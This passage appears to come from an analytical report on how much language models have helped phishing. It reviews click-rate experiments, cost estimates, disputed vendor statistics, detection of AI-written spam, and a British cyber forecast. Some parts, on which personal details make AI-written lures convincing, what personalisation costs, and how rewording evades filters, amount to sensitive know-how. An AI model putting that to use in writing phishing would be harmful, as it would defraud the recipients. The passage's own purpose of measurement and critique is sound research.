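### More detail is not always better

Among the people with the most public information about them, emails personalised by models had a click rate of 6.3%, only slightly above the 5.5% for generic emails. Czybik and colleagues compared the profiles with the finished emails and found that when a model had a lot of information about someone, it paraphrased more and strayed further from the facts. Another possible explanation is that these people get many conference invitations and have learned to ignore them.

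In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) varied how much detail GPT-4o had about the recipient when it wrote phishing emails. They asked 180 American workers about their jobs, had the model write each of them eight emails, and asked how convincing the emails were. At the lowest of four levels of detail, they gave the model only the person's workplace. At the highest, they also gave it the person's name, job title and duties, a colleague's name and a project the two shared.

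Each extra level raised the odds that someone would choose "open the link" by 28%. For example, if 20% chose it at the lowest level, about 34% would choose it at the highest. The participants knew that every email was fake phishing, so these figures reflect opinions about the emails, not click rates. Their explanations are probably more informative than the numbers. They found an email more believable when its details fitted their work, and said that wrong or vague details gave it away, as did a request that would normally come through another channel.

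*Impact of AI Personalization on Email Clicks and Conversions*, a Utrecht University thesis, describes a phishing test inside a professional services firm. Emails with details about the organisation led more people to complete the requested action than emails with details about the individual. Both did better than generic emails from the firm's earlier exercises, though that comparison is weaker because the earlier emails were sent at a different time.

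A few correct facts therefore help a criminal a good deal, and a long dossier may add nothing. This makes automated personalisation easier than it sounds, since a quick web search often finds only a few facts, but those are enough to help.

### The subject matters more than the author

The cleanest comparison of human and machine writing is *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), for which Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues worked with a large American university's security team to send test emails to 9,129 employees. Lateral phishing is phishing from an account inside the victim's own organisation, usually one that a criminal has taken over.

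GPT-4 and a communications professional each wrote three emails from the same instructions. The researchers then lightly edited the professional's emails so that both versions matched in sender, subject, urgency and amount of personal detail. They also recorded whether people entered information on the fake page.

| Email | Clicked, human-written | Clicked, GPT-4 | Entered data, human-written | Entered data, GPT-4 |
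|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request from the recipient's supervisor | 21.7% | 21.3% | 10.6% | 11.1% |
| Glasses for a coming solar eclipse | 6.7% | 10.3% | 2.5% | 4.2% |
| Offer of a remote job | 4.5% | 4.8% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| All three | 10.9% | 12.2% | 4.8% | 5.4% |

GPT-4 was ahead overall by 1.2 points on clicks, with a margin of error of about 1.3, so the two writers were roughly level. GPT-4 did clearly better only on the eclipse email. Each writer produced just one eclipse email, so GPT-4 may simply have written a better one that time.

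Changing the subject made a far bigger difference. The professional's email written as if from a supervisor got almost five times as many clicks as the professional's job offer. Bethany and colleagues sent a questionnaire to the people who had entered data, and the 34 who completed it put the most weight on the email's internal address. A language model can write in a supervisor's style, but it does not by itself give a criminal access to the supervisor's account.

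This is good evidence for the assumption behind the forecasts. Over thousands of emails, GPT-4, a model from 2023, deceived people about as well as a professional writer, up to the point where they handed over information. The result also casts doubt on whether better prose alone would make phishing much more effective, because the professional's prose did no better than GPT-4's, and neither could make a weak pretext work.

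### Why 54% and 10% can both be right

Automated emails had a click rate of 54% in Heiding and colleagues' experiment and about 10% in Czybik and colleagues'. These figures could both be correct, because a click rate depends on the recipients and the circumstances as well as on the email, and the two experiments differed in almost every respect.

The 101 volunteers had signed up to receive targeted emails and had told the researchers their field and where they studied or worked. The German staff had not volunteered, had regular phishing training, and had just been told to watch for suspicious messages. The models in the German experiment started with only an email address and were much smaller than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

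The human-written emails help show how much the circumstances mattered. The experts' emails scored 54% with the volunteers and 24% with the staff, and the ordinary phishing emails scored 12% and 4%. If the AI emails had fallen in the same proportion as the experts' emails, they would have gone from 54% to about 24%, but they fell to 10%. The weaker models may explain the extra drop, although some of it could be due to chance in the smaller experiment.

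People who did not volunteer also click at high rates. Czybik and colleagues mention an experiment by Weinz and others with 36,699 participants in several organisations, in which machine-written emails got click rates above 30%, particularly in smaller companies. There is no single click rate for AI phishing that forecasters can use. The useful number from each experiment is the difference in click rates between emails sent to similar people under the same conditions.

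A test on older people in California has no such comparison. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, worked with Reuters journalists to recruit 108 volunteers from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club. They sent each person one to three machine-written emails. Twelve people (11%) clicked, a rate of 4.5% across the 268 emails sent.

The researchers describe those 12 people as "compromised", though they had only opened a link. The test shows that some older people will click on links in AI-written phishing emails, but nobody received a human-written email for comparison, so it doesn't show whether AI makes them more likely to click. The volunteers knew they were in a study of emails, which may have made them more careful than usual.

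All these tests used emails designed to get a click. They did not measure how well a model wins someone's trust over weeks of chat, which other researchers have begun to test. The security-training company Hoxhunt has also run contests between AI and human phishers.

### The price of a click

The argument that AI helps phishers rests more on low cost than on persuasion. Czybik and colleagues spent three cents on each personalised email, mostly on computing. Heiding and colleagues paid OpenAI and Anthropic about four cents an email. They add another cent for web domains, because spam filters tend to block a domain after about 100 phishing emails and the criminal must then buy a new one.

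Human labour costs more per click than AI, even where wages are low. Heiding and colleagues put the world's average wage at $2.25 an hour, so the seven minutes that the German expert spent on each email would cost 26 cents. With a click rate of 24%, each click would cost about $1.08. The models' emails cost three cents each and had a click rate of 10.4%, so each click cost about 29 cents, even though the emails were less than half as effective as the expert's. Real phishing experts also presumably charge more than $2.25 an hour.

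Generic emails are harder to beat on cost, because the same text goes to everyone and each extra copy costs almost nothing. In the German experiment, personalising 100 emails cost $3 and brought in about 4.5 more clicks, or about 66 cents per extra click. A criminal with millions of stolen addresses might get those clicks more cheaply by sending more copies of a generic email. Someone targeting a particular company can't do that, because it has a limited number of employees. Cheap personalisation should therefore matter most in targeted attacks.

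Heiding and colleagues also estimate profits. They multiply the click rate by the chance that a click leads to money and by an average haul of $136, then subtract the costs. They conclude that AI can make phishing up to 50 times more profitable. But nobody has measured the chance that a phishing click leads to money, so they use conversion rates from legitimate online marketing, where 0.6% to 7.9% of clicks lead to a sale, depending on the industry.

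Phishing may be quite different from selling. In the American university experiment, 44% of the people who clicked then entered data, far more than the share of clicks that lead to a sale. But a criminal who steals a password may still have trouble emptying the account.

The estimate also depends on the 54% click rate. Heiding and colleagues assume that the automated system costs $16,120 to build and that each email costs just under nine cents, including a minute of someone's time at the low wage. The phisher breaks even after 2,832 targets at their highest conversion rate, 9,878 at the middle rate of 2.35%, and 45,860 at the lowest. Putting the German click rate of 10.4% into the same formula raises the break-even point to about 16,000 targets at the highest conversion rate and 66,000 at the middle rate. At the lowest rate, the phisher loses a fraction of a cent on every email and never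 breaks even. If the system runs without that minute of human time, the phisher instead makes about three and a half cents an email at the lowest rate and breaks even after more than 460,000 targets.

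## The claim that ChatGPT multiplied phishing email

Criminals may send many more phishing emails if each one costs only a few cents to write. In October 2023, the security company SlashNext reported that phishing emails had risen 1,265% since the launch of ChatGPT, and in May 2024 it raised the figure to 4,151%. Journalists and researchers have repeated these numbers, but the main industry-wide count of phishing sites fell over the same months.

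### What SlashNext counted

SlashNext (2023) announced the 1,265% rise in a press release for its yearly report on phishing. In the headline, it dated the rise from ChatGPT's launch and declared "a new era of cybercrime fueled by generative AI". The company sells software that checks email, web pages and phone messages for threats. Alarming figures help its business, which is a reason to look closely at this one but not to assume it is false.

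The number of phishing emails that SlashNext's own systems detected rose 1,265% from the last quarter of 2022 to the third quarter of 2023, to 13.65 times its starting level. According to Osterman Research's *Some thoughts on SlashNext's 2023 report on phishing* (2023), a short analyst note, SlashNext detected an average of 31,000 phishing attacks a day but did not disclose how many emails it had scanned to find them.

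Without the number of emails scanned, nobody outside the company can interpret the rise. A vendor might scan a million emails in one quarter and find 1,000 phishing emails. A year later, with more customers and a better detector, it might scan five million and find 13,650. Its count would have risen 1,265%, but phishing would have gone only from 0.1% to 0.27% of the mail it scans, and the better detector might explain part of that increase.

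The daily count probably started low. To average 31,000 while multiplying by 13.65, it would have had to start at roughly 4,000 to 5,500, depending on whether it grew by equal amounts or equal percentages each quarter. Most of the starting quarter also came before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022.

The later figure is harder to follow. SlashNext's *Alarming spike in phishing, BEC and other message-based attacks* reported a 341% rise in malicious messages over six months, "on top of" an 856% rise over the prior 12 months, and a 4,151% rise since ChatGPT's launch. The six months ended in March 2024, according to MediaPost's *AI Phishing Bait Technology Drives Massive Surge*.

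SlashNext seems to have reached its figure of 4,151% by compounding two smaller rises, 856% and 341%. Together these multiply a count by about 42 (9.56 × 4.41), and a 4,151% rise multiplies it by 42.5. But the 856% covers roughly the same year for which SlashNext had previously reported a rise of 1,265%. The company may have changed what it counted, since the 856% includes other kinds of message as well as email. Compounding the 341% with the original 1,265% would have given a rise of about 5,900%. SiliconANGLE (2024) read the 856% as growth over the most recent 12 months, in which case it overlaps with the 341% and the two don't compound.

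### From a date to a cause

SlashNext's evidence that ChatGPT was responsible consisted mainly of timing, a survey of about 300 security professionals, and research into criminals' use of chatbots on the dark web. Criminals' interest in chatbots is evidence that some of them were using the technology, but it cannot show that the technology caused a thirteenfold rise.

The claim became stronger as it spread. Security Boulevard's *SlashNext* (2023) stated in its headline that ChatGPT "led to" the jump. Two years later *Send to which account?* (2025), an academic paper about a chatbot that replies to scammers, cited the 1,265% figure from a magazine article headlined "Report links ChatGPT to 1265% rise in phishing emails". A reader of the paper would have had to trace the figure back through the magazine article and the press release to learn that it came from a vendor's count of its own detections.

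In a later report, SlashNext attributed a similar jump partly to phishing kits, ready-made packages that let criminals run sophisticated attacks with little effort, according to KnowBe4's summary, *Credential Phishing Increased by 703% in H2 2024*. A kit can supply a convincing fake login page whether or not a language model wrote the email.

### Counting phishing sites

The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG) is an industry association founded in 2003 that collects reports of phishing from its members and the public. In APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 4th Quarter 2022*, as in its other quarterly reports, an "attack" means a unique phishing website. APWG tries to count each site once, even if criminals advertise it through thousands of different links.

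APWG's main figure counts phishing sites, so it is a poor measure of email volume. If a criminal uses a model to write 10,000 different emails that all lead to the same fake bank site, the count rises by one, and an emailed invoice with no link doesn't raise it at all. APWG also counts unique subject lines in the phishing emails people report. It calls these "email campaigns" and has described the count as a rough proxy for the amount of phishing.

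| Year | Phishing sites reported to APWG | Change from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 779,200 | |
| 2020 | 1,845,814 | +137% |
| 2021 | 2,847,773 | +54% |
| 2022 | 4,744,699 | +67% |
| 2023 | 4,987,809 | +5% |
| 2024 | 3.76 million | −25% |
| 2025 | 3.8 million | +1% |

The steep growth came before ChatGPT. Communications Today's *Phishing attacks continue to shatter records through end of 2022* gives the totals for the first four years and repeats APWG's statement that phishing had been growing at 150% a year. The totals show average growth of about 83% a year. APWG may have meant that each year's total was at least 150% of the previous year's, which is true.

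APWG's quarterly count of phishing attacks rose from 230,554 in early 2020 to 1,270,883 in the third quarter of 2022. APWG attributed the last part of that rise partly to heavy attacks on a few brands. A forecast made in November 2022 by extending the trend, without considering language models, would have predicted a large increase in 2023, but the actual increase was 5%.

McKinsey's *Phishing with AI is cybersecurity's new hook* charts the number of phishing sites each year, reaching nearly 5 million in 2023. It describes that as a 138% increase on 2022 and notes that ChatGPT was launched in 2022. Its 2023 total agrees with APWG's, but its 2022 total of about 2 million is less than half of APWG's. That discrepancy accounts for most of the apparent surge.

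APWG's figures for the quarters SlashNext compared look like this.

| Quarter | SlashNext's count, compared with late 2022 | APWG phishing sites | APWG email campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2022 | | 1,350,037 | 252,823 |
| Q3 2023 | +1,265% | 999,956 (−26%) | 94,012 (−63%) |
| Q1 2024 | +4,151% | 963,994 (−29%) | 116,473 (−54%) |

(The campaign figures, and the last figure for sites, are sums of monthly counts. A subject line that appeared in two months may therefore count twice.)

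APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2023* gives only 888,585 sites for the starting quarter, the last of 2022. This is probably a mistake, because the three monthly counts add up to the higher figure and APWG's total for the year is consistent only with that figure. Even with the lower figure, the rise to the third quarter of 2023 would be 13%, about a hundredth of what SlashNext reported.

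SlashNext's figure probably reflects its own customers, its detector or a few large campaigns. Both organisations could be right, since one counted messages and the other counted sites, but only if criminals were sending about 18 times as many emails per site by late 2023 without using more subject lines. That seems much less likely, especially since varying the wording of an email is one of the easiest things to do with a language model.

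A single campaign can greatly affect BEC figures. In APWG's report for the fourth quarter of 2025, the security company Fortra says that BEC attempts to obtain wire transfers rose 136% in one quarter. It attributes the increase to one gang, Scripted Sparrow, which it estimates sends up to 6 million emails a month about bogus invoices for executive coaching. Fortra doesn't mention AI as a cause.

### Why the count fell

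The number of phishing sites APWG recorded fell by nearly half in two months, from 597,789 in April 2023 to 306,847 in June. The way criminals wrote their emails probably had little to do with the drop.

A better explanation is that phishers lost a source of free domain names. The company Freenom had been giving them away in five national domains, including Tokelau's .tk and Mali's .ml. According to APWG's report for the fourth quarter of 2023, phishers had used Freenom domains in 14% of attacks worldwide in past years. Freenom stopped free registrations in January 2023, and phishers had used up their stock by the middle of the year. Krebs on Security (2023) reported a steep drop in Freenom phishing sites around the time Meta sued the company for ignoring complaints about them.

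Freenom's disappearance can't explain the whole 38% drop in the quarterly total between the first and third quarters of 2023. If Freenom's share was still about 14%, its loss would account for at most 14 of those 38 points, and only if no phisher found a replacement. But many phishers did find one. Domain Name Wire's *New phishing report names and shames TLDs registrars* (2024) describes an analysis by the consultancy Interisle, which found that phishers moved to cheap new domains and to free subdomains, such as blog addresses, and that their use of subdomains rose 51% in a year.

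Other observers also saw a fall, so it was probably not just a quirk of APWG's data. According to APWG's report for the third quarter of 2023, the Cybercrime Information Center, which gathers data from several sources, saw phishing peak around the turn of the year and then return to mid-2022 levels. OpSec Security, a brand-protection company, found that fraud volumes fell in the second quarter and then levelled off.

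Some phishing also moved to phone calls and text messages, which a count of websites covers badly. OpSec recorded almost 260% more phishing by phone call in the last quarter of 2023 than a year earlier. Crane Authentication, another APWG member, reported that text-message phishing grew by 30% to 40% a quarter in 2025. Language models can write text messages as easily as emails, so a flat count of sites doesn't rule out growth in other channels.

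The way people report phishing also distorts APWG's counts. APWG relies partly on users forwarding suspicious emails, but mail systems now sometimes block the forwarded messages because they contain dangerous links. APWG named this blocking as a problem when the number of email campaigns fell from 81,710 in the third quarter of 2025 to 45,355 in the fourth. The number then fell to 35,583 in the first quarter of 2026 and rose to 83,951 in the second, with more than half of that quarter's campaigns arriving in June. Abrupt changes in either criminals' behaviour or reporting could explain this pattern. The count of phishing sites should be less affected, because APWG's members also submit web addresses directly.

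The quarterly count of phishing sites has been rising again, from 853,244 in the last quarter of 2025 to 971,181 in the first quarter of 2026 and 1,069,681 in the second, according to APWG's second-quarter report. June 2026, with 425,808 sites, was the highest month since April 2023. The second-quarter total was still 34% below the record set in early 2023, when ChatGPT was a few months old and language models were far weaker.

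APWG's figures make thirteenfold or fortyfold growth in phishing email since 2022 very hard to believe. They do not rule out a smaller increase, because they have gaps and APWG does not measure how much phishing email criminals send.

### Estimating how much of it a machine wrote

The number of phishing emails could stay flat even if the share written by AI changed greatly. The AI shares of 51% for spam and 14% for BEC come from a collaboration between Barracuda, Columbia University and the University of Chicago. *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025) describes the method.

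The researchers started with hundreds of thousands of malicious and unwanted emails that Barracuda had caught between February 2022 and April 2025. They treated all the emails sent before ChatGPT's release as human-written, and generated a varied set with language models to test against.

Next, the researchers ran three existing detectors of machine-written text on both sets to measure their false alarms and misses. Some such detectors learn statistical regularities from labelled examples, while others use a language model to measure how predictable the wording is, since models tend to produce likely words. The researchers then applied all three to the emails sent after ChatGPT's release.

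All three detectors flagged a growing share over time. For the headline estimates, the researchers used the most precise one, meaning the one whose flags were most often right. The reason is easiest to see in a formula. Let s be the true AI share, t the fraction of machine-written emails the detector catches, and f the fraction of human-written emails it wrongly flags. Then

share flagged = s × t + (1 − s) × f

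If f is close to zero, so is the second term, and the share flagged is about s × t. Since t is at most 1, the share flagged can't be much larger than s. For example, suppose a model wrote 600 of 1,000 emails, and a detector catches 85% of those and wrongly flags one of the other 400. It flags 511 emails, or 51%, when the true share is 60%. This is why Hao and colleagues describe their results as "at least" about 51% and 14%.

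The lower bound depends on human spammers writing in 2025 much as they did in 2022. If they began writing more formally, or if spam shifted towards polished advertising, the detector could be wrongly flagging more human-written emails than it did among the old ones. That could change the estimate somewhat, but it seems unlikely to explain a rise from almost nothing to half.

The starting assumption also means the method can't identify earlier misuse. If a few criminals had used GPT-2 or GPT-3 to write emails before November 2022, and the detectors had flagged those emails, the researchers would have counted them as false alarms. The study can't show that nobody used language models for spam in those years, because it assumes that almost nobody did.

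The sample is also limited to emails that Barracuda caught, so if machine-written emails get past filters more often than human-written ones, their true share of all malicious emails would be higher. The 14% for BEC may be a larger underestimate than the 51% for spam, because BEC emails are often only a few sentences long and give detectors less text to analyze.

Press coverage sometimes merged the two figures. Greenberg wrote in *Over Half of All Spam Emails Are Now AI-generated* that AI was responsible for 51% of "all malicious and spam emails". The 51% applies only to spam, and the researchers' lower bound for the more dangerous category was about a quarter of that.

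### Polishing and rewording

If attackers mainly use models to polish and reword their emails, as Hao and colleagues concluded, that would help explain why the AI share is so much higher for spam than for BEC. A spammer sends the same pitch to many people, and filters can learn to recognise repeated messages, so varying the wording helps. Someone pretending to be a company's finance director may need only a line such as "Are you at your desk?" A model can do little to improve that, and a flawless paragraph might look less like the work of a hurried executive.

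Rewording also inflates the AI share, because the researchers estimated the share of emails, not of spammers. If one spammer sends 5,000 emails reworded by a model, and ten others each send 480 they wrote themselves, the AI share is 51%, although only one spammer in eleven uses AI.

People who write emails for a living, including spammers, have started using language models, which probably explains some of the increase too. Mimecast's *How ChatGPT Upended Email* describes another company's attempt to detect AI-written text, this time in email generally, and also reports an increase.

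### Why a high share is not a large effect

The AI share can be high even when the uplift is tiny. If a spammer who spends ten minutes writing a message to a million people uses a model instead, the AI share of that campaign goes from zero to 100%, but the spammer saves perhaps nine minutes. The share can also be low when the uplift is large. A business email compromise gang might write almost everything by hand but use a model for one reply in fluent German that secures a $50,000 transfer.

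Researchers can't measure uplift in real attacks without knowing how often machine-written and human-written emails succeeded against similar targets. Barracuda's collection contains emails the company detected, with no record of who would have replied or paid. The phishing experiments compare the two kinds of email, but only up to the point where the target clicks or enters data.

The share of emails written by AI can, however, be used to test SlashNext's claim about cause. If phishing rose by 1,265% and language models wrote all the additional emails, then models must have written about 93% of phishing emails by the third quarter of 2023. Hao and colleagues' estimates for a year and a half later were far lower, although criminals were using models more by then. If models wrote 51% of the emails, people would still have had to write almost seven times as many as before, and ChatGPT would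 not explain that increase.

The researchers' figures are minimums and concern a different company's mail, so they do not strictly contradict the claim. But for both to be correct, the detector would have to miss nearly half of machine-written spam and about 85% of machine-written BEC. The BEC figure matters because SlashNext classed 68% of the phishing it found as BEC, according to Osterman Research.

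The site counts and the AI shares suggest that criminals mostly used language models to write messages they would have sent anyway. The number of phishing sites was about 20% lower in 2025 than in 2022, while the AI share of spam rose from close to zero to at least half. Neither set of figures rules out that phishing would have declined further without AI.

### What this confirms of the 2019 warning

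OpenAI warned in February 2019 that people could use models to "automate the production of spam/phishing content". Hao and colleagues provide good evidence for the part about spam. In their data, the AI-generated share of spam began to rise after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and passed 50% by April 2025.

The phishing half has weaker support. The researchers did not separately report what share of phishing emails with links was AI-generated, and much spam is only advertising. BEC was the form of email fraud they did measure, and people may still have written most of those messages in 2025. "Automate" also overstates what the study found, because a criminal who asks a model to correct or reword a draft has still decided what the message should say.

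OpenAI's 2019 warning did not predict that phishing would multiply, so the failure of SlashNext's claim that AI had multiplied phishing shouldn't count against that warning. But a forecaster could easily have appeared to succeed by choosing the wrong data source. A 2022 prediction that phishing would increase tenfold within a year would have come true by SlashNext's count and failed badly by APWG's.

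## The British cyber agency's forecast of January 2024

On 24 January 2024, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, a two-year forecast that draws on classified intelligence as well as industry, academic and public sources. The forecast expresses likelihood in words that have official percentages attached, whereas OpenAI and the 2018 report used words such as "could" and "might", which readers cannot turn into probabilities.

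### What the agency predicted

NCSC's main judgement was that AI "will almost certainly increase the volume and heighten the impact of cyber attacks". Cyber attacks include much more than fraud, such as ransomware, in which criminals lock an organisation's files and demand money. But NCSC expected AI to help attackers mainly with social engineering, which means manipulating people into revealing information or doing something useful to the attacker. Models could already converse convincingly with victims and write lures without the spelling and translation mistakes that often reveal phishing, and NCSC thought it highly likely that this use would increase. It also wrote, without giving a probability, that in the period to 2025 everyone, however knowledgeable, would find it difficult to tell whether an email or password-reset request was genuine.

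The NCSC rated the expected uplift for each type of attacker and task as minimal, moderate, plain "uplift" or significant. It gave the top rating only once, to phishing and other social engineering by less-skilled attackers, such as opportunistic criminals and novice hackers for hire. It added that these attackers were starting from a low base. For example, a beginner whose emails fool one recipient in 1,000 could triple that rate with a model's help and still be much less effective than a gang whose emails fool one in 100.

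The forecast's two-year period ended on 24 January 2026. Some of its judgements run only "to 2025", which could mean the start or the end of that year.

### What "almost certainly" means

The percentages come from a yardstick kept by the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), the office that sets standards for British government intelligence analysts. PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) lists seven terms.

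| Term | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0 to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

The NCSC saw a "realistic possibility", meaning slightly less than an even chance, that expertise and money would matter less to attackers as better models spread.

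PHIA prefers words to percentages because a figure such as 55% would look too precise for judgements that mostly don't rest on quantitative data. It also has a separate confidence rating of high, moderate or low for the quality of the evidence and analysis. Two events can both be "highly likely" even if one judgement rests on years of good data and the other on a few reports. NCSC published no confidence ratings with its forecast, so readers cannot tell which judgements were better supported.

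The NCSC used "almost certain" or "almost certainly" nine times. If each of those judgements had a 95% chance of being right, and they were independent, the chance that all nine were right would be about 63% (0.95⁹). One wrong judgement would therefore be unsurprising, but the chance of two or more would be only about 7%. Several of the nine overlap, however, so they would tend to be right or wrong together.

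### Three versions that can be checked

The forecasts below add a quantity and a data source to each of three NCSC judgements so that they can be judged right or wrong. The agency did not make these forecasts, which are only illustrations.

| NCSC's judgement | A resolvable version | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will increase the volume of attacks | More UK businesses will report phishing in the government's 2025/26 survey than the 42% in 2023/24 | At least 95% | False: 38% |
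| AI will heighten the impact of attacks | UK customers will lose more through payments that fraudsters trick them into making in 2025 than in 2023 | At least 95% | True: £576.4m, up from £459.7m |
| Less-skilled attackers will gain significantly in spear phishing | By the end of 2025, a trial will show novices getting at least 50% more clicks with a chatbot than without one | At least 95% | Not tested in the experiments described earlier |

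The versions of the forecast about phishing reports and payment losses can be checked against data, but they leave out AI's effect. The share of businesses reporting phishing fell from 42% to 38%, but if it would have fallen to 30% without AI, then AI raised it by eight percentage points. NCSC's wording allows for this, but nobody can measure what the share would have been without AI. The phishing version also covers only one kind of cyber attack, and it counts the businesses affected rather than the attacks.

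The version about novices still includes the effect of AI, because a trial can compare people who have a chatbot with people who don't. But NCSC never said how large a "significant" uplift was, so the 50% figure is arbitrary, and volunteers would have to stand in for criminals. NCSC's judgement was probably right about writing emails. In the American university experiment, GPT-4 deceived staff about as well as a professional writer, and most novice criminals presumably write worse than a professional.

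### Phishing against businesses

The phishing figures come from the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Interviewers questioned 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025 about the previous 12 months, a period within the two years covered by NCSC's forecast. The fall from 42% to 38% was statistically significant and came largely from small businesses, where the share fell from 49% to 40%. The share of businesses reporting that someone had impersonated them or their staff online also fell, from 17% to 12%.

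DSIT counted a business that received one phishing email the same as one that received thousands, so the number of emails could have risen while the share of businesses fell. About 29% of affected businesses reported breaches or attacks of any kind at least weekly, and the reported frequencies had barely changed in a year. In longer interviews, some organisations said phishing was increasing, but DSIT could not tell whether attacks had increased or monitoring software had improved.

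The survey also records only the attacks that businesses notice, and NCSC had predicted that AI would make phishing harder to notice. If NCSC was right, some businesses that received phishing emails would wrongly report that they had received none. That probably doesn't explain much of the fall, because a business would have to miss every phishing email for a year, including the crude ones. Better spam filters seem a more likely explanation.

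DSIT's figures cannot isolate AI's effect. Most organisations in the longer interviews assumed that criminals used AI to write phishing emails but had no direct knowledge of it. DSIT also changed the wording of its main question in 2023/24, so there is no comparable trend from earlier years.

The survey gives only weak evidence about impact. Among businesses that had a breach or attack, 19% reported a bad outcome such as stolen money or lost files, compared with 16% a year earlier, which DSIT treats as little change. The share of all businesses reporting ransomware fell from 3% to 1%. NCSC had thought it "likely" that AI would contribute to the global ransomware threat, and a fall in Britain alone isn't enough to show that this forecast was wrong.

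### Fraud against the public

The forecast about volume would have looked much better if judged against the Crime Survey for England and Wales. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) runs this survey by interviewing people at home. It estimated that there were 3.2 million frauds in the year ending March 2024 and 4.5 million in the year ending June 2026, a rise of about 40%.

Some of that rise may have come before NCSC's forecast. The estimate rose 31%, to 4.2 million, in the survey for the year ending March 2025. Each interview covers the previous 12 months, so that survey includes frauds from as early as April 2023. The starting figure was also lower than the 3.4 million frauds ONS had estimated for the year ending March 2017, long before ChatGPT.

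The most recent increase, 11% in a year, came from bank and credit account fraud, in which criminals typically use someone else's card or account details. Criminals can get those details by phishing or buy them after a data breach, and the victim may never learn how they were obtained. ONS divides fraud by type and does not separate out cases in which the criminal used AI.

Computer misuse, which covers hacking and viruses, is closer to what most people mean by a cyber attack. The ONS estimates that computer misuse rose 23% in the latest year, to 817,000 incidents, but was still 54% below its 2017 level.

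### Money lost from bank accounts

UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) gives the losses that banks and other payment firms report to their trade body. In authorised push payment fraud, a criminal tricks the account holder into sending the money. In unauthorised fraud, the criminal makes the payment, for example with stolen card details.

| | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised push payment losses | £583.2m | £459.7m | £576.4m |
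| Unauthorised losses | £730.4m | £708.7m | £703.4m |
| Cases of both kinds | 3.11 million | 2.97 million | 4.06 million |

Authorised losses rose 25% between 2023 and 2025, but this only returned them to about their level in 2021, the year before ChatGPT was released. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) puts authorised losses at £316 million for the first half of 2026, 22% more than a year earlier, while unauthorised losses fell 2%.

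Losses by type of scam are a better test of how NCSC expected AI to help. Losses from fake invoices and from messages impersonating a chief executive, bank or police officer fell to their lowest levels since 2020 or 2021, and together came to about £139 million in 2025. They should have risen if polished impersonation emails were driving overall losses. The growth came from purchase, investment, romance and advance-fee scams, which cost victims £437 million, 35% more than in 2024. In an advance-fee scam, the victim pays up front for a prize, job or loan that never arrives. UK Finance reports that 66% of authorised fraud began online and another 17% through telecoms.

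Language models may well have helped with the scams that grew, since romance and investment fraud can involve weeks of chat, but UK Finance does not record whether they did. It also counts a case only once someone has confirmed the fraud, so some of the 2025 cases began years earlier.

Others have been readier to blame AI. City AM ran the headline *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims*, although UK Finance's breakdown has no category for AI. In a foreword to the annual report, BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, which sell fraud detection, write that criminals use AI to scale up their attacks and that phishing attempts rose 140%, but they don't show how many of those attempts involved AI.

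Since October 2024, payment firms have had to reimburse eligible victims of authorised fraud, which gives the firms a stronger reason to prevent it. An independent report for the payments regulator found that the policy reduced losses in its first year, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026). AI could have increased losses while the policy reduced them, and the totals show only the combined effect.

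### The assessment of May 2025

The NCSC published a new forecast, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, on 7 May 2025, more than eight months before the period of the old one ended. It kept the central claim that AI would increase attacks by improving existing methods, but its confidence in that claim is unclear. The NCSC wrote in its key judgements that AI would "almost certainly" make intrusions more efficient, "leading to an increase in frequency and intensity of cyber threats". Later it called an increase in volume and impact only "highly likely". If "almost certainly" applies just to efficiency, the NCSC had lowered its probability of an increase from at least 95% to between 80% and 90%. If it applies to the whole sentence, the two statements are hard to reconcile.

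In its later assessment, NCSC dropped the table of uplifts and did not mention phishing or ransomware. It mentioned social engineering once, saying that attackers were almost certainly already using AI for it. It now expected the most significant development to be AI that helps attackers find and exploit flaws in software. It still expected novices to gain from a low base, but in opportunistic information gathering and disruption.

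Under PHIA's published standards, analysts should explain how their key judgements differ from earlier ones. NCSC wrote that the new assessment built on the old one, but did not say whether the old forecast was on course or why the new one left out phishing. Perhaps AI-written phishing had become too ordinary to need a forecast. Less than a year into the two-year period, the foreword to the annual review from NCSC (2024) already described criminals as "using AI to increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks", but it gave no figures to support this.

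### Could the forecast have failed?

NCSC's prediction that AI "will increase volume and impact" is almost impossible to refute, because NCSC gave no starting level, amount or data source and named no result that would count against it. NCSC also expected defenders' use of AI to offset some of the effect, but didn't estimate how much, so good defence could explain even a fall in attacks. It wrote that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks "will indicate that threat actors have been able to effectively harness AI". By that rule, any broad enough rise supports the forecast, including one caused by a new criminal gang or a shortage of security staff.

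The forecast's defenders can reply that such assessments exist to help people prepare. When the NCSC announced the forecast, it also urged organisations and individuals to protect themselves. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, the government uses the same yardstick in national risk planning to score the likelihood of malicious attacks over two years. People who plan for attacks can't wait for perfect statistics. A successful warning may also make the forecast look less accurate, since fewer businesses will fall victim if they act on it.

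This justifies publishing a warning on limited evidence, but not leaving out the size of the threat. A company that expects 5% more phishing needs a different budget from one that expects five times as much. The NCSC's narrower judgements were more useful for preparation. Once a company learns that good spelling no longer shows an email is genuine, it can change its staff training and start confirming payment requests by phone, whatever happens to the national totals.

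The NCSC could have kept those judgements and also named a result that would make it reconsider them, such as a fall in the share of businesses reporting phishing by 2025/26. That share fell from 42% to 38%, so the NCSC would have had to explain the drop.

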